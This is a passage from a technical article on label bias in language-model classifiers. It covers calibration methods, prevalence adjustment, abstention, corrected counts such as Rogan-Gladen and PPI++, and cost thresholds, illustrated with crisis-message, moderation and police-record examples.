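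*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that corrections based on "N/A" or random words can fail on tasks that compare two texts. If the prompt asks whether an answer follows from a question and both are "N/A", the model favours "entailment" for a good reason, because the texts match. The correction treats this preference as bias and penalises the label on every real case. Random words failed on the same task, possibly because accidental connections between them and the solved examples influenced the model.

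Batch calibration uses real, unlabelled texts instead of artificial inputs. It averages the model's log-scores for each label over a batch of these texts and subtracts the averages from each text's scores. The operator can update the averages as new texts arrive. In tests on Google's PaLM 2 with one solved example, the method had the best average result over 13 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested a more flexible method that fits a cluster of scores to each class and draws a curved boundary between the clusters, but it tended to overfit.

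Leave-one-out calibration, from Reif and Schwartz, uses the labelled examples already in the prompt. The operator removes one example, asks the model to label its text using the remaining examples, and repeats this for each example. If the example stayed in the prompt, the model could copy its label. The operator then averages the model's probabilities with equal weight for each true label, as BiasScore does, so that an uneven mix of examples doesn't distort the estimate.

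In *Beyond Generation*, Wang and Liu (2025) have the model write the calibration texts itself. Their method, synthetic-data calibration, gives the model eight solved examples and has it continue the list with new inputs. They average the model's label probabilities over 40 such inputs to estimate its label bias. They warn that the generated texts may be unlike real ones in fields with specialised language.

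RBCorr, by Bhatt and Ivanova, uses about 100 real, labelled texts, with equal numbers from each class. It averages the log-probability of each label over these texts, then subtracts that average from the label's score on each new text. Larger calibration sets improved accuracy only slightly.

### Comparing the corrections

Reif and Schwartz compared several of these methods on their 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt contained few or no solved examples, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained eight or more. Leave-one-out calibration performed much better than both methods on prompts with 8 or 16 examples.

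They also tried fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. Training on sixteen labelled examples per task raised performance more than any calibration method did. However, RSD, the measure of uneven accuracy across classes, stayed relatively high, and BiasScore, the measure of lopsided probabilities, increased. Leave-one-out calibration came close to LoRA's performance with less bias on both measures and far less computation. The researchers fine-tuned only two models, each with 7 billion parameters.

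Wang and Liu ran a similar comparison on 276 tasks. The table shows their averages for a small Llama 3 model.

| Method | Texts used for the estimate | Micro-F1 | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Contextual | "N/A" | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| Domain-context | Random words from the task | 0.610 | 0.385 |
| Leave-one-out | The solved examples | 0.654 | 0.275 |
| Synthetic-data | Texts the model invents | 0.663 | 0.257 |
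| Leave-one-out and synthetic-data | Both of these | 0.668 | 0.227 |

The estimates improve as the calibration texts become more like real inputs. In a preliminary test, Wang and Liu averaged over all the real texts of each task, and the RSD fell to 0.194. The last three rows differ little, so an operator could reasonably choose whichever method is easiest to run.

Bhatt and Ivanova measured how much accuracy newer models can still gain from these adjustments. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1-8B with two solved examples.

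| Test and model | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (bAbI), raw | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI), tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), raw | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), tuned | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
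| Science exam questions (MMLU), raw | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Science exam questions (MMLU), tuned | 56.5% | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

On the reading test, the raw model could already distinguish most right answers from wrong ones, but its preference for one label hid this ability. RBCorr cut that bias from 0.410 to 0.009. On the science questions, the raw model had little bias to remove, and accuracy hardly changed. Contextual calibration made the raw model much worse on these questions by introducing a strong new bias.

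A correction can also improve accuracy without making the labels much more even. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised the raw model's accuracy the most but reduced its bias by only 0.029, while RBCorr reduced it by 0.222. An operator who needs the right number of positive labels might therefore prefer the correction with the smaller gain in accuracy.

Corrections transfer poorly between models and datasets, as they do between prompts. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, a correction estimated on one model kept at least 80% of its benefit on another model of the same family in only 105 of 1,008 cases. A correction applied to a different dataset did so in 200 of 912 cases. On average, using a correction estimated on another model made the bias slightly worse, so an operator who upgrades the model should estimate the correction again.

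### When positive cases are rare

These methods all try to remove a model's preference for certain labels, but they use two different standards for an unbiased model. Contextual calibration aims for equal scores for every label on an empty text. A model can meet this standard and still label 98% of real messages harmless because their content is harmless. Batch calibration aims for equal average scores over the real messages, which is appropriate only if the classes are about equally common.

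Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages (2%) are dangerous. A model classifies them with a d' of 2, the evidence is equally spread out in both classes, and the model's scores would be correct probabilities if half the messages were dangerous. The table shows the results at four cut-offs.

| How the operator sets the cut-off | Cut-off | Dangerous messages caught, of 200 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,800 | Total flagged |
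|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scores on an empty text | 0.50 | 168 | 1,555 | 1,723 |
| Even average log-scores over the batch | 0.13 | 195 | 4,744 | 4,939 |
| Correct number of flags | 0.92 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Probability of danger above 50% at 2% prevalence | 0.98 | 34 | 16 | 50 |

Batch calibration makes this model flag almost half of all messages, and only 4% of those flags are correct. Most messages are harmless, so the average score for "dangerous" is low, and the method corrects for this as if it were a bias in the model. Bhatt and Ivanova's test sets were balanced, so they could not reveal this problem. Batch calibration also makes each message's label depend on the other messages in the batch.

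RBCorr and leave-one-out calibration avoid the problem because they give each true class equal weight. In this example, they would put the cut-off near 0.50. But both methods need labelled positive cases, and finding the 50 positives for RBCorr's calibration set would require labelling about 2,500 random messages at this prevalence. With synthetic texts, the result depends on how many dangerous messages the model generates.

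Even a cut-off of 0.50 produces more than eight times as many flags as there are dangerous messages. The scores assume equal classes, so the operator still has to adjust them for the true prevalence, π. For a score s, the adjusted odds are

adjusted odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. At a prevalence of 2%, the second factor is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. This gives adjusted odds of 0.031, so a message that looked more likely dangerous than not has only about a 3% chance of being dangerous. A message needs a score of 0.98 to reach an adjusted probability of 50%. Bhatt and Ivanova cite a precedent for their method, a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues on adjusting a classifier to new class proportions.

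The adjusted probability is accurate only if the prevalence and the score are. If the prevalence is actually 4%, a score of 0.6 becomes about 0.06, twice the earlier result. Overconfident scores cause larger errors. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.67 after adjustment, but if the score should have been 0.9, the correct result is only 0.16. The operator should therefore check the scores against labelled cases before adjusting them. The formula also assumes that dangerous messages look the same whether they are common or rare.

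The adjustment alone can't determine which messages the service should act on, because that also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Of the four cut-offs, 0.98 results in the fewest errors, but with it the service misses 166 of the 200 dangerous messages.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

All the corrections above need label probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. An operator can estimate them by asking the same question many times, with the model set to vary its answers, and counting how often each label appears. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest this for closed models but expect it to be less precise. If 12 of 20 answers are "Yes", the 95% confidence interval for the probability of "Yes" runs from about 39% to 78%.

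Repeated sampling is especially weak when positive cases are rare, because the cut-off may then be close to 1. Even if the model answers "Yes" 20 times out of 20, its probability of answering "Yes" could still be 0.84. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability exceeds 0.98 would take about 150 "Yes" answers in a row for a single message.

Taking the majority answer over many runs reduces random variation but does not remove label bias. If the model answers "Yes" 60% of the time only because it is biased toward that word, the majority answer will nearly always be "Yes".

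Averaging over different orders of the answer options, as described earlier, still works without probabilities, but each order requires another query. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, needs fewer queries because it reorders the options on only a sample of questions and uses the result to correct the rest. Bhatt and Ivanova compared RBCorr with a version of PriDe that adds 15% to the computation. Across four Llama 2 models answering exam questions, RBCorr reduced bias more on two and PriDe on the other two. Like averaging over orders, PriDe only addresses a preference for a position or a letter.

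An operator can also ask the model to rate each message's danger from 0 to 100 and use labelled messages to choose the cut-off. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. It works only if dangerous messages usually get higher ratings than harmless ones, and no cut-off can separate messages with the same rating.

### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A system can abstain when the model is unsure and send the case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) developed a method for abstaining that limits the error rate among the verdicts the model gives. They tested it on LLM judges that decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct.

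The operator first runs the judge on a calibration set with known correct verdicts and records its uncertainty on each case, measured as the entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False". Entropy is highest when both probabilities are 0.5. For each possible uncertainty limit, the operator counts how many verdicts the judge would give and how many of them would be wrong. From these counts, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives an upper bound on the true error rate with 95% confidence. The operator picks the limit that allows the most verdicts while keeping this bound below the target.

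For example, suppose the target error rate is 10% and the judge would give 200 verdicts, 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, with an upper bound of about 9.5%, which is below the target, so the operator can use this limit. With 15 errors, the bound would be about 11%, and the limit would be too loose. A target of 5% requires at least 59 verdicts, even if none is wrong.

If the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. The system accepts the new verdict if the judge's uncertainty is within a second limit, and abstains otherwise.

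Badshah and colleagues tested 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, and the average error rate stayed at or below the target in all of them. But with strict targets, people had to judge most of the cases. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it gave a verdict on every case at a 20% target, 63% at 10% and 12% at 5%. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the shares were 74%, 4% and zero.

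The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as the cases the system will handle. Any change to the task, the judge or the model it grades requires a new calibration. Changes in web search results could also break the guarantee, although the error rates stayed below target when the researchers repeated the searches three months later. The main version of the method needs the judge's probabilities, and the researchers leave judges that don't provide probabilities to future work.

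The proof also applies only to uncertainty limits fixed in advance, but in the main experiments Badshah and colleagues used the calibration data to choose the best pair of limits. They describe a stricter version that accounts for this search. At a 20% target, it reduced the share of cases with a verdict from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions, another dataset. They consider this version overly cautious and expect the achievable share to be closer to the original figures.

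Another weakness is that the "correct" verdicts in the main results came from a small language model that compared each answer with reference answers. The bound therefore limits disagreement with that model, which could be wrong or biased.

When positive cases are rare, limiting the overall error rate is not enough, just as high accuracy is not enough. If 2% of messages are dangerous, a model that confidently answers "No" to every message has a 2% error rate and would meet a 5% target. A crisis service would need a separate limit on the share of dangerous messages that the system labels "No", which requires a calibration set with enough dangerous messages.

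Label bias also makes abstention less efficient. If a model gives "Yes" 0.7 on an empty text, the most ambiguous messages will score around 0.7, but entropy is highest at 0.5, so people would review the wrong cases. Subtracting the model's preference for "Yes" before measuring uncertainty should help, though Badshah and colleagues did not test this.

### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

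With two labels, subtracting the same amount from every case's log-odds changes the criterion but not d', because the cases stay in the same order from least to most likely positive. This is true of all the calibration methods above, the prevalence adjustment and a new cut-off on a requested rating. Abstention doesn't improve the model's discriminability either, although the remaining verdicts are more accurate because people handle the harder cases.

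To improve discriminability, the operator has to change how the model weighs the evidence or give it more evidence. Fine-tuning can help because it changes how the model responds to each text, not just its preference for a label. Written reasoning can also help. In Kotte's test of Zephyr on hateful tweets, brief reasoning raised d' from about 1.2 to 1.6. Averaging the model's answers to several differently worded questions may help a little by cancelling random variation.

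Another option is to let the model search for more information, but it can be hard to tell whether a gain in accuracy comes from better evidence or from a shift in the model's threshold. In Badshah and colleagues' results on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, web search raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 44% to 88%. If most of the answers it judged were wrong, however, becoming stricter would also have raised its accuracy.

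They also tried the search prompt without any search results. On HotpotQA, at a 20% target, the judge then gave a verdict in 57% of cases, compared with 5% without a second attempt and 74% with real search results. The paper's text gives 7% as the best result without search, although this prompt reached 57%. Much of the gain on HotpotQA therefore seems to come from the wording of the prompt. Reporting the judge's error rates separately for correct and incorrect answers would show how far each change moved the criterion and how far it raised d'.

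## How label bias distorts counts and later analyses

Many operators want a total as well as a label for each text. A crisis service may want to know how many of its messages describe a danger, and a researcher may want to know how often police officers deal with vulnerable people. Label bias distorts these totals most when positive cases are rare.

### Counting rare cases

Suppose models A and B from the first section label 1,000 messages, of which 20 are dangerous. Model A still catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, while model B catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%.

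| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught, of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged, of 980 | 294 | 98 |
| Messages flagged in total | 312 | 112 |
| Precision | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Flags per dangerous message | 15.6 | 5.6 |

On the balanced set, B gave the positive label too rarely. Here the same model gives it more than five times as often as it should, because its 98 false alarms outnumber the 6 dangerous messages it misses.

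If r is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence, missed labels and false alarms cancel out when

π(1 − r) = (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = f / (f + 1 − r)

This crossover point, the prevalence at which a model's total is correct, is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% for A and 0.1 / 0.4 = 25% for B. A model overcounts when prevalence is below its crossover point and undercounts when prevalence is above it. Zephyr's total was correct in Kotte's test because the prevalence of hateful tweets, 43%, happened to equal Zephyr's crossover point.

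A model that almost never wrongly flags a text can undercount even fairly rare cases. Given the models' error rates in *MultiSoc-4D*, the crossover, where missed cases and false flags cancel out, is at about 1.4%. Hateful comments made up 9% of the sample, so the models undercounted them.

Changes in prevalence are also hard to detect from the share of messages flagged. When the true share of dangerous messages rises by one percentage point, the flagged share rises by only r − f percentage points, which is 0.6 for both A and B. If dangerous messages doubled from 2% to 4% of all messages, A's flagged share would rise from 31.2% to 32.4% and B's from 11.2% to 12.4%.

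Counting very rare cases requires an extremely low false positive rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Each day the system samples items, and a language model labels them.

In one worked example, 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of those views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million views, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, giving a measured share of 0.19%, nearly double the true one. Even if the model caught only half the violating views, the total would still be 50% too high. False alarms can multiply a total many times over, while missed violations can at most remove all the true cases from it. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly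 to lower the false positive rate, while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

The error rates in this example are hypothetical, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but it does publish differences between labellers. On an expert-labelled test set for one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false positive rate was 6 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. The gap is probably much smaller on ordinary views, most of which are far from borderline. But even a gap of 0.1 percentage points would matter when the true share is 0.1%.

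### Correcting a total

An operator who knows a model's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share, p, to the true one. Rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share, p = rπ + f(1 − π), gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For A, it gives (0.312 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 2%, and for B, (0.112 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 2%. Both models therefore lead to the correct total, although A flagged nearly three times as many messages as B. The correction doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

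The corrected shares are exactly right because the example uses the expected number of errors. In a real set of 1,000 messages, the number of false alarms would vary by chance. Even with r and f known exactly, the 95% range for the corrected share would be 2% plus or minus 4.7 points for A and 3.1 points for B, so the corrected share could be negative. With 100,000 messages, the ranges would shrink to about plus or minus 0.5 points for A and 0.3 points for B.

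Labelling more messages does not reduce an error in f. If the operator believed that A's false positive rate was 29% instead of 30%, the corrected share would be 3.6%, and if they believed it was 31%, it would be 0.3%. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 8,100 checked harmless messages for A and 3,500 for B. B is therefore better for counting rare cases, although both models have the same d'.

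Pinterest monitors its labeller's error rates but normally reports the uncorrected share. As a rule of thumb, it corrects the share once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It also makes the correction if the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

The denominator, r − f, is Youden's J, which measures how well the model separates the two classes. The correction divides any error in p or f by J, so a J of 0.1 makes that error ten times as large. If r equals f, the flags contain no information about prevalence and the formula has no solution.

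### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a model's labels on all the texts with human labels on a random sample of them. The operator measures how much larger a share of the sample the model flags than humans do, then subtracts that difference from the share the model flags in the full set.

Suppose B flags 11.2% of 100,000 messages, and people check a random sample of 2,000, of which B flagged 11.9% and people found 2.1% dangerous. PPI subtracts the 9.8-point difference from B's overall rate and estimates the prevalence at 11.2 − 9.8 = 1.4%. If the true share is 2%, the human labels alone gave a closer estimate. The sample happened to contain a few more of B's false alarms than usual, and PPI lowered the estimate as if the sample had contained too many dangerous messages.

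A refined version, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

π = h + λ(p − pₛ)

Here h and pₛ are the human and model shares in the sample, and p is the model's share on the full set. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The best λ depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. For B it is about 0.6 when half the messages are dangerous and 0.12 when 2% are. In the example, λ = 0.12 gives an estimate of 2.0%.

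*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to model B, assuming 2,000 human labels and enough model labels to make chance variation in p negligible. Each figure is half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Method | 2% of messages dangerous | 50% of messages dangerous |
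|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.6 | ±2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.2 | ±2.8 |
| PPI | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | ±0.6 | ±1.7 |

B's labels make the estimate noticeably more precise when half the messages are dangerous, but add almost nothing when 2% are. At 2%, an operator who used Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI would do worse than one who ignored the model. When cases are rare, a model may be more useful for choosing which texts to check. Pinterest uses risk scores from its other safety models to choose which items enter the daily sample, then weights the results to correct for this selection. For the same number of labels, this raised the share of violating items in the samples by 6 to 11 times.

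Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answer to a rival model's, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each of the three comparisons had 414 to 494 human verdicts, and the methods could use only a tenth of them. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but in some comparisons they never contained the true value.

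These results favour PPI++ over the other corrections, but the judges were weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46) and seem to have contributed little. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ again had some of the narrowest intervals in simulations with prevalence from 10 to 90%, but prevalence below 10% remains untested.

### Error rates from other texts

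All these corrections can fail if the checked texts differ from the ones being counted. Suppose a crisis service measures a 10% false positive rate for B in one city and uses that figure to correct counts in another, where local slang raises the rate to 15%. If 2% of the second city's messages are dangerous, B flags 16.1% of them all, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 10.2%, about five times the true share.

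Reusing error rates reduces the need for expensive human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this practice by comparing Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy.

| Method | Gemma's lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
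|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval still firmly excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of rates could not fit both. Using separate rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

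Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's J for each model with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. But these checks can miss a problem. On maths questions, the models had almost identical accuracy and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

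Error rates can also vary within a single set of texts. Pinterest counts views, so one wrongly flagged item that many people see affects the result more than a hundred that hardly anyone sees. If the labeller makes more mistakes on popular items, its average error rate per item will be lower than the rate needed to correct a share of views. Dobi and colleagues therefore check the labeller on items drawn with the same method as the main sample, and weight the errors in the same way.

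PPI and PPI++ allow for errors that vary from text to text, as long as people check a random sample of the same set. This makes only the overall total reliable, and the estimate for one city or topic can still be wrong unless the operator corrects it with human labels from that group.

### Vulnerable people in police records

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) used corrected totals to estimate how often incidents recorded by a UK police force involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. Their data were 2,977 incident logs covering three months in one area.

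The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and the secure computer could run only a small model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to copy the labels GPT-4o-mini had given 10,000 examples from published Boston police reports. They divided logs of more than 400 words into parts, which produced 3,850 texts.

For each indicator, the model first quoted up to two passages that might be evidence. If it found any, it graded the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. Relins and Birks ran this five times per text and indicator, with some randomness in the output. The model was very consistent when it found nothing, but its grades for the strength of evidence often varied between runs. They combined the five answers into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence", and gave each log the highest label of any of its parts.

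Splitting a long log into parts and keeping the highest label given to any part can add false flags. If each part independently had a 10% chance of a wrong flag, a log in five parts would have a 41% chance of at least one. Relins and Birks also suspect that splitting the logs increased the number of flags, but they couldn't test this.

One reviewer then checked 250 of the texts for all four indicators. The reviewer agreed with at least 96% of the "no evidence" labels for each indicator and with all 57 "strong evidence" labels for mental ill health. For substance misuse, the reviewer downgraded or rejected 18 of the 34 "strong evidence" labels. The model treated a single instance of drug use as long-term misuse and confused alcohol with drugs. Elsewhere, it took hospital visits as signs of mental ill health and hotel stays as signs of homelessness.

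The researchers used this review to calculate how often each model label should have been a different one. They then applied these rates to all 3,850 texts. To get confidence intervals, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the reviewed texts each time. The table gives the share of logs with any evidence, uncertain or strong.

| Indicator | Model's labels | Corrected (95% interval) | Overcount |
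|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) | 1.3 times |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) | 1.5 times |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) | 2.6 times |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) | 3.3 times |

Rarer indicators had larger overcounts, as we would expect from their low base rates. The model's error rates also differed between indicators, so rarity may not fully explain the pattern.

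For substance misuse, the correction reduces the total from 380 logs to about 150, but it can't show which of the 380 were mislabelled. Relins and Birks advise against using the labels to make decisions about individual cases.

The interval for substance misuse is probably too narrow. The reviewer found no missed cases among 166 "no evidence" texts, so none could appear in the resampled sets. But finding none in 166 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. If the model missed cases at that rate, the corrected share would rise by about 1.5 points. The reviewer also saw the model's labels while checking them, which may have encouraged agreement. Relins and Birks acknowledge that they had only one reviewer, but argue that most of the rejected flags were obvious errors.

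The force's own records are no substitute, because control-room staff left many logs that described a vulnerability unmarked. They marked only 34 logs as involving substance misuse, and the model classified 11 of those as showing no evidence of it.

The mix of training examples may have caused the over-flagging. Of the 10,000 examples, 8,000 contained evidence of a vulnerability, whereas most incidents in the UK logs showed no evidence of any given indicator. Tuning on such a mix could teach a model to expect evidence, much as GPT-3 copied the majority label in its prompt. Relins and Birks do not make this connection. They suggest that over-flagging may be a property of the task, because several untuned models also over-flagged in their earlier study of the Boston reports. That earlier result is good evidence that the training mix was not the only cause, but the mix could still have made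 the problem worse. Training the same model again on a more realistic mix would test this.

### Comparing groups

Researchers also use labels to compare groups, and label bias can hide a real difference or create a false one. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 messages from each of two cities, and the true shares of dangerous messages are 2% and 4%. With perfect labels, the difference is 3.7 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the cities differ. With B's labels, the measured shares are 11.2% and 12.4%, and the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error, so the researcher would probably report no difference.

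Differences in a model's error rates between groups can create a false difference in its counts. Say both cities have a true share of 2%, but slang raises B's false positive rate from 10% to 15% in one of them. B then flags 16.1% of messages in that city and 11.2% in the other, and this difference is 4.5 times its standard error.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, using several prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they ran one regression with human labels and another with the model's labels, then checked whether the two agreed on if there was a statistically significant difference and,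 if so, its direction.

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. This risk averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did, so it does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. For comparison, someone who answered "no difference" half the time and otherwise guessed the direction would have a risk of 62.5%.

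Missed differences were more common than false ones. Depending on model size, the models missed 31 to 59% of the differences that appeared in the human labels. Some of these errors occurred because a tiny change in the labels can move a result across the strict cut-off for statistical significance. Close to the cut-off, the error rate approached 70%. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are well behind today's best. Newer ones may do better, but even the highly accurate models in the study sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

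The "hacking" in the title means choosing a model or prompt because it gives the desired result. When there was no real difference to find, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a false one for 94% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction for 68% of hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

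Human labels helped most against false positives, where an analysis finds a difference that doesn't exist. The false positive rate was around 10% with only 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections can remove bias but can't supply information that a weak labeller failed to capture. Two of them brought the false positive rate down to the intended level but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

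### Training a classifier on a model's labels

Companies and researchers sometimes use a language model's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, which may then copy the model's label bias. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, using German TikTok comments and the label "anti-immigrant". Their pool contained 25,974 comments that another model had selected as being about immigration.

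GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments when asked one general question. It flagged 21.8% when asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Qwen3.5-122B flagged 30.6% with the same two questions. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate with the single question was 29 percentage points higher than people's, and using the two questions reduced the gap to less than one point.

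Even with two questions, GPT-5.2 probably flagged about a quarter too many comments as anti-immigrant. It flagged 21.8%, close to the 21.7% of the test set that people labelled anti-immigrant, but the researchers had deliberately added extra comments to the test set that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question. Comments flagged that way made up 40% of the test set, compared with 30% of the pool, and people confirmed about half of those flags. Adjusting for the extra flags gives a human rate of roughly 17% for the whole pool.

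The researchers trained four small classifiers separately on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost about $28. Three of the four had a higher average F1 when trained on GPT-5.2's labels. The balance of errors depended on which model had supplied the labels. For every anti-immigrant comment they missed, the classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 2.13 acceptable ones when trained on human labels, 2.15 when trained on GPT-5.2's and 3.23 when trained on Qwen's. The training method gave extra weight to the rarer class, which may explain why even the classifiers trained on human labels flagged too many comments.

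Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11 to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39% for those trained on Qwen's. If a platform sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, the reviewers will see fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

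Hakimi and colleagues found a large bias on one topic, border control, with both models and every question they used. The models flagged 45 to 63 percentage points more of these comments than people did, but this had a negligible effect on the overall results. If a topic makes up 1% of comments, flagging 50 percentage points too many of them raises the overall share flagged by only half a point. A moderator who acted on these labels would remove many acceptable comments about border policy, and could not detect the problem from the overall F1 score.

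## Weighing missed labels against over-assigned ones

Moderators and crisis workers have to act on individual labels, and a corrected total doesn't help them decide what to do about any one message. Some of those labels will be wrong, and missing a real case rarely does the same amount of harm as raising a false alarm (in medicine, the two errors are called under-triage and over-triage). How readily a model should give the positive label depends on the harm from each error and on how likely the case is to be real.

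### The cost threshold

Suppose a message has probability p of being dangerous. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a dangerous message and C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless one, each compared with labelling that message correctly. If a crisis service flags the message, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the service leaves it unflagged, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

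p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The service therefore has to judge how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss, but it doesn't have to put a value on a life. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and at 100 times it is about 1%.

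If a team can't agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they can also use the rule in reverse to find the ratio a given threshold implies. Someone who flags every message with at least a 2% chance of being dangerous is implicitly treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

The probability must be the actual chance that a message is dangerous, not the model's raw score. In the earlier example, a message with a score of 0.6 had only a 3% chance of being dangerous at a prevalence of 2%, so a service with a 5% threshold should leave it unflagged. The harm of a miss is also easy to overstate, because it should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If the service can help only half of the people it reaches in time, a miss should count as half the harm they suffer.

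### Why rare cases need a larger difference in cost

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them dangerous, model A misses 2 dangerous messages and raises 294 false alarms, while model B misses 6 and raises 98. Choosing A prevents 4 misses but adds 196 false alarms, or 49 for each miss prevented. A is therefore the better model only if a miss does more harm than 49 false alarms.

On the balanced set of 100 messages, A prevented 10 misses but caused 10 extra false alarms, so it was better if a miss was even slightly worse than a false alarm. A test set with equal classes greatly understates the harm that over-flagging will do in use.

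The table gives the total cost of the errors on the 1,000 messages, counted in false alarms.

| Cost of one miss | Model A | Model B | No flags at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 304 | 128 | 100 |
| 20 | 334 | 218 | 400 |
| 49 | 392 | 392 | 980 |
| 100 | 494 | 698 | 2,000 |

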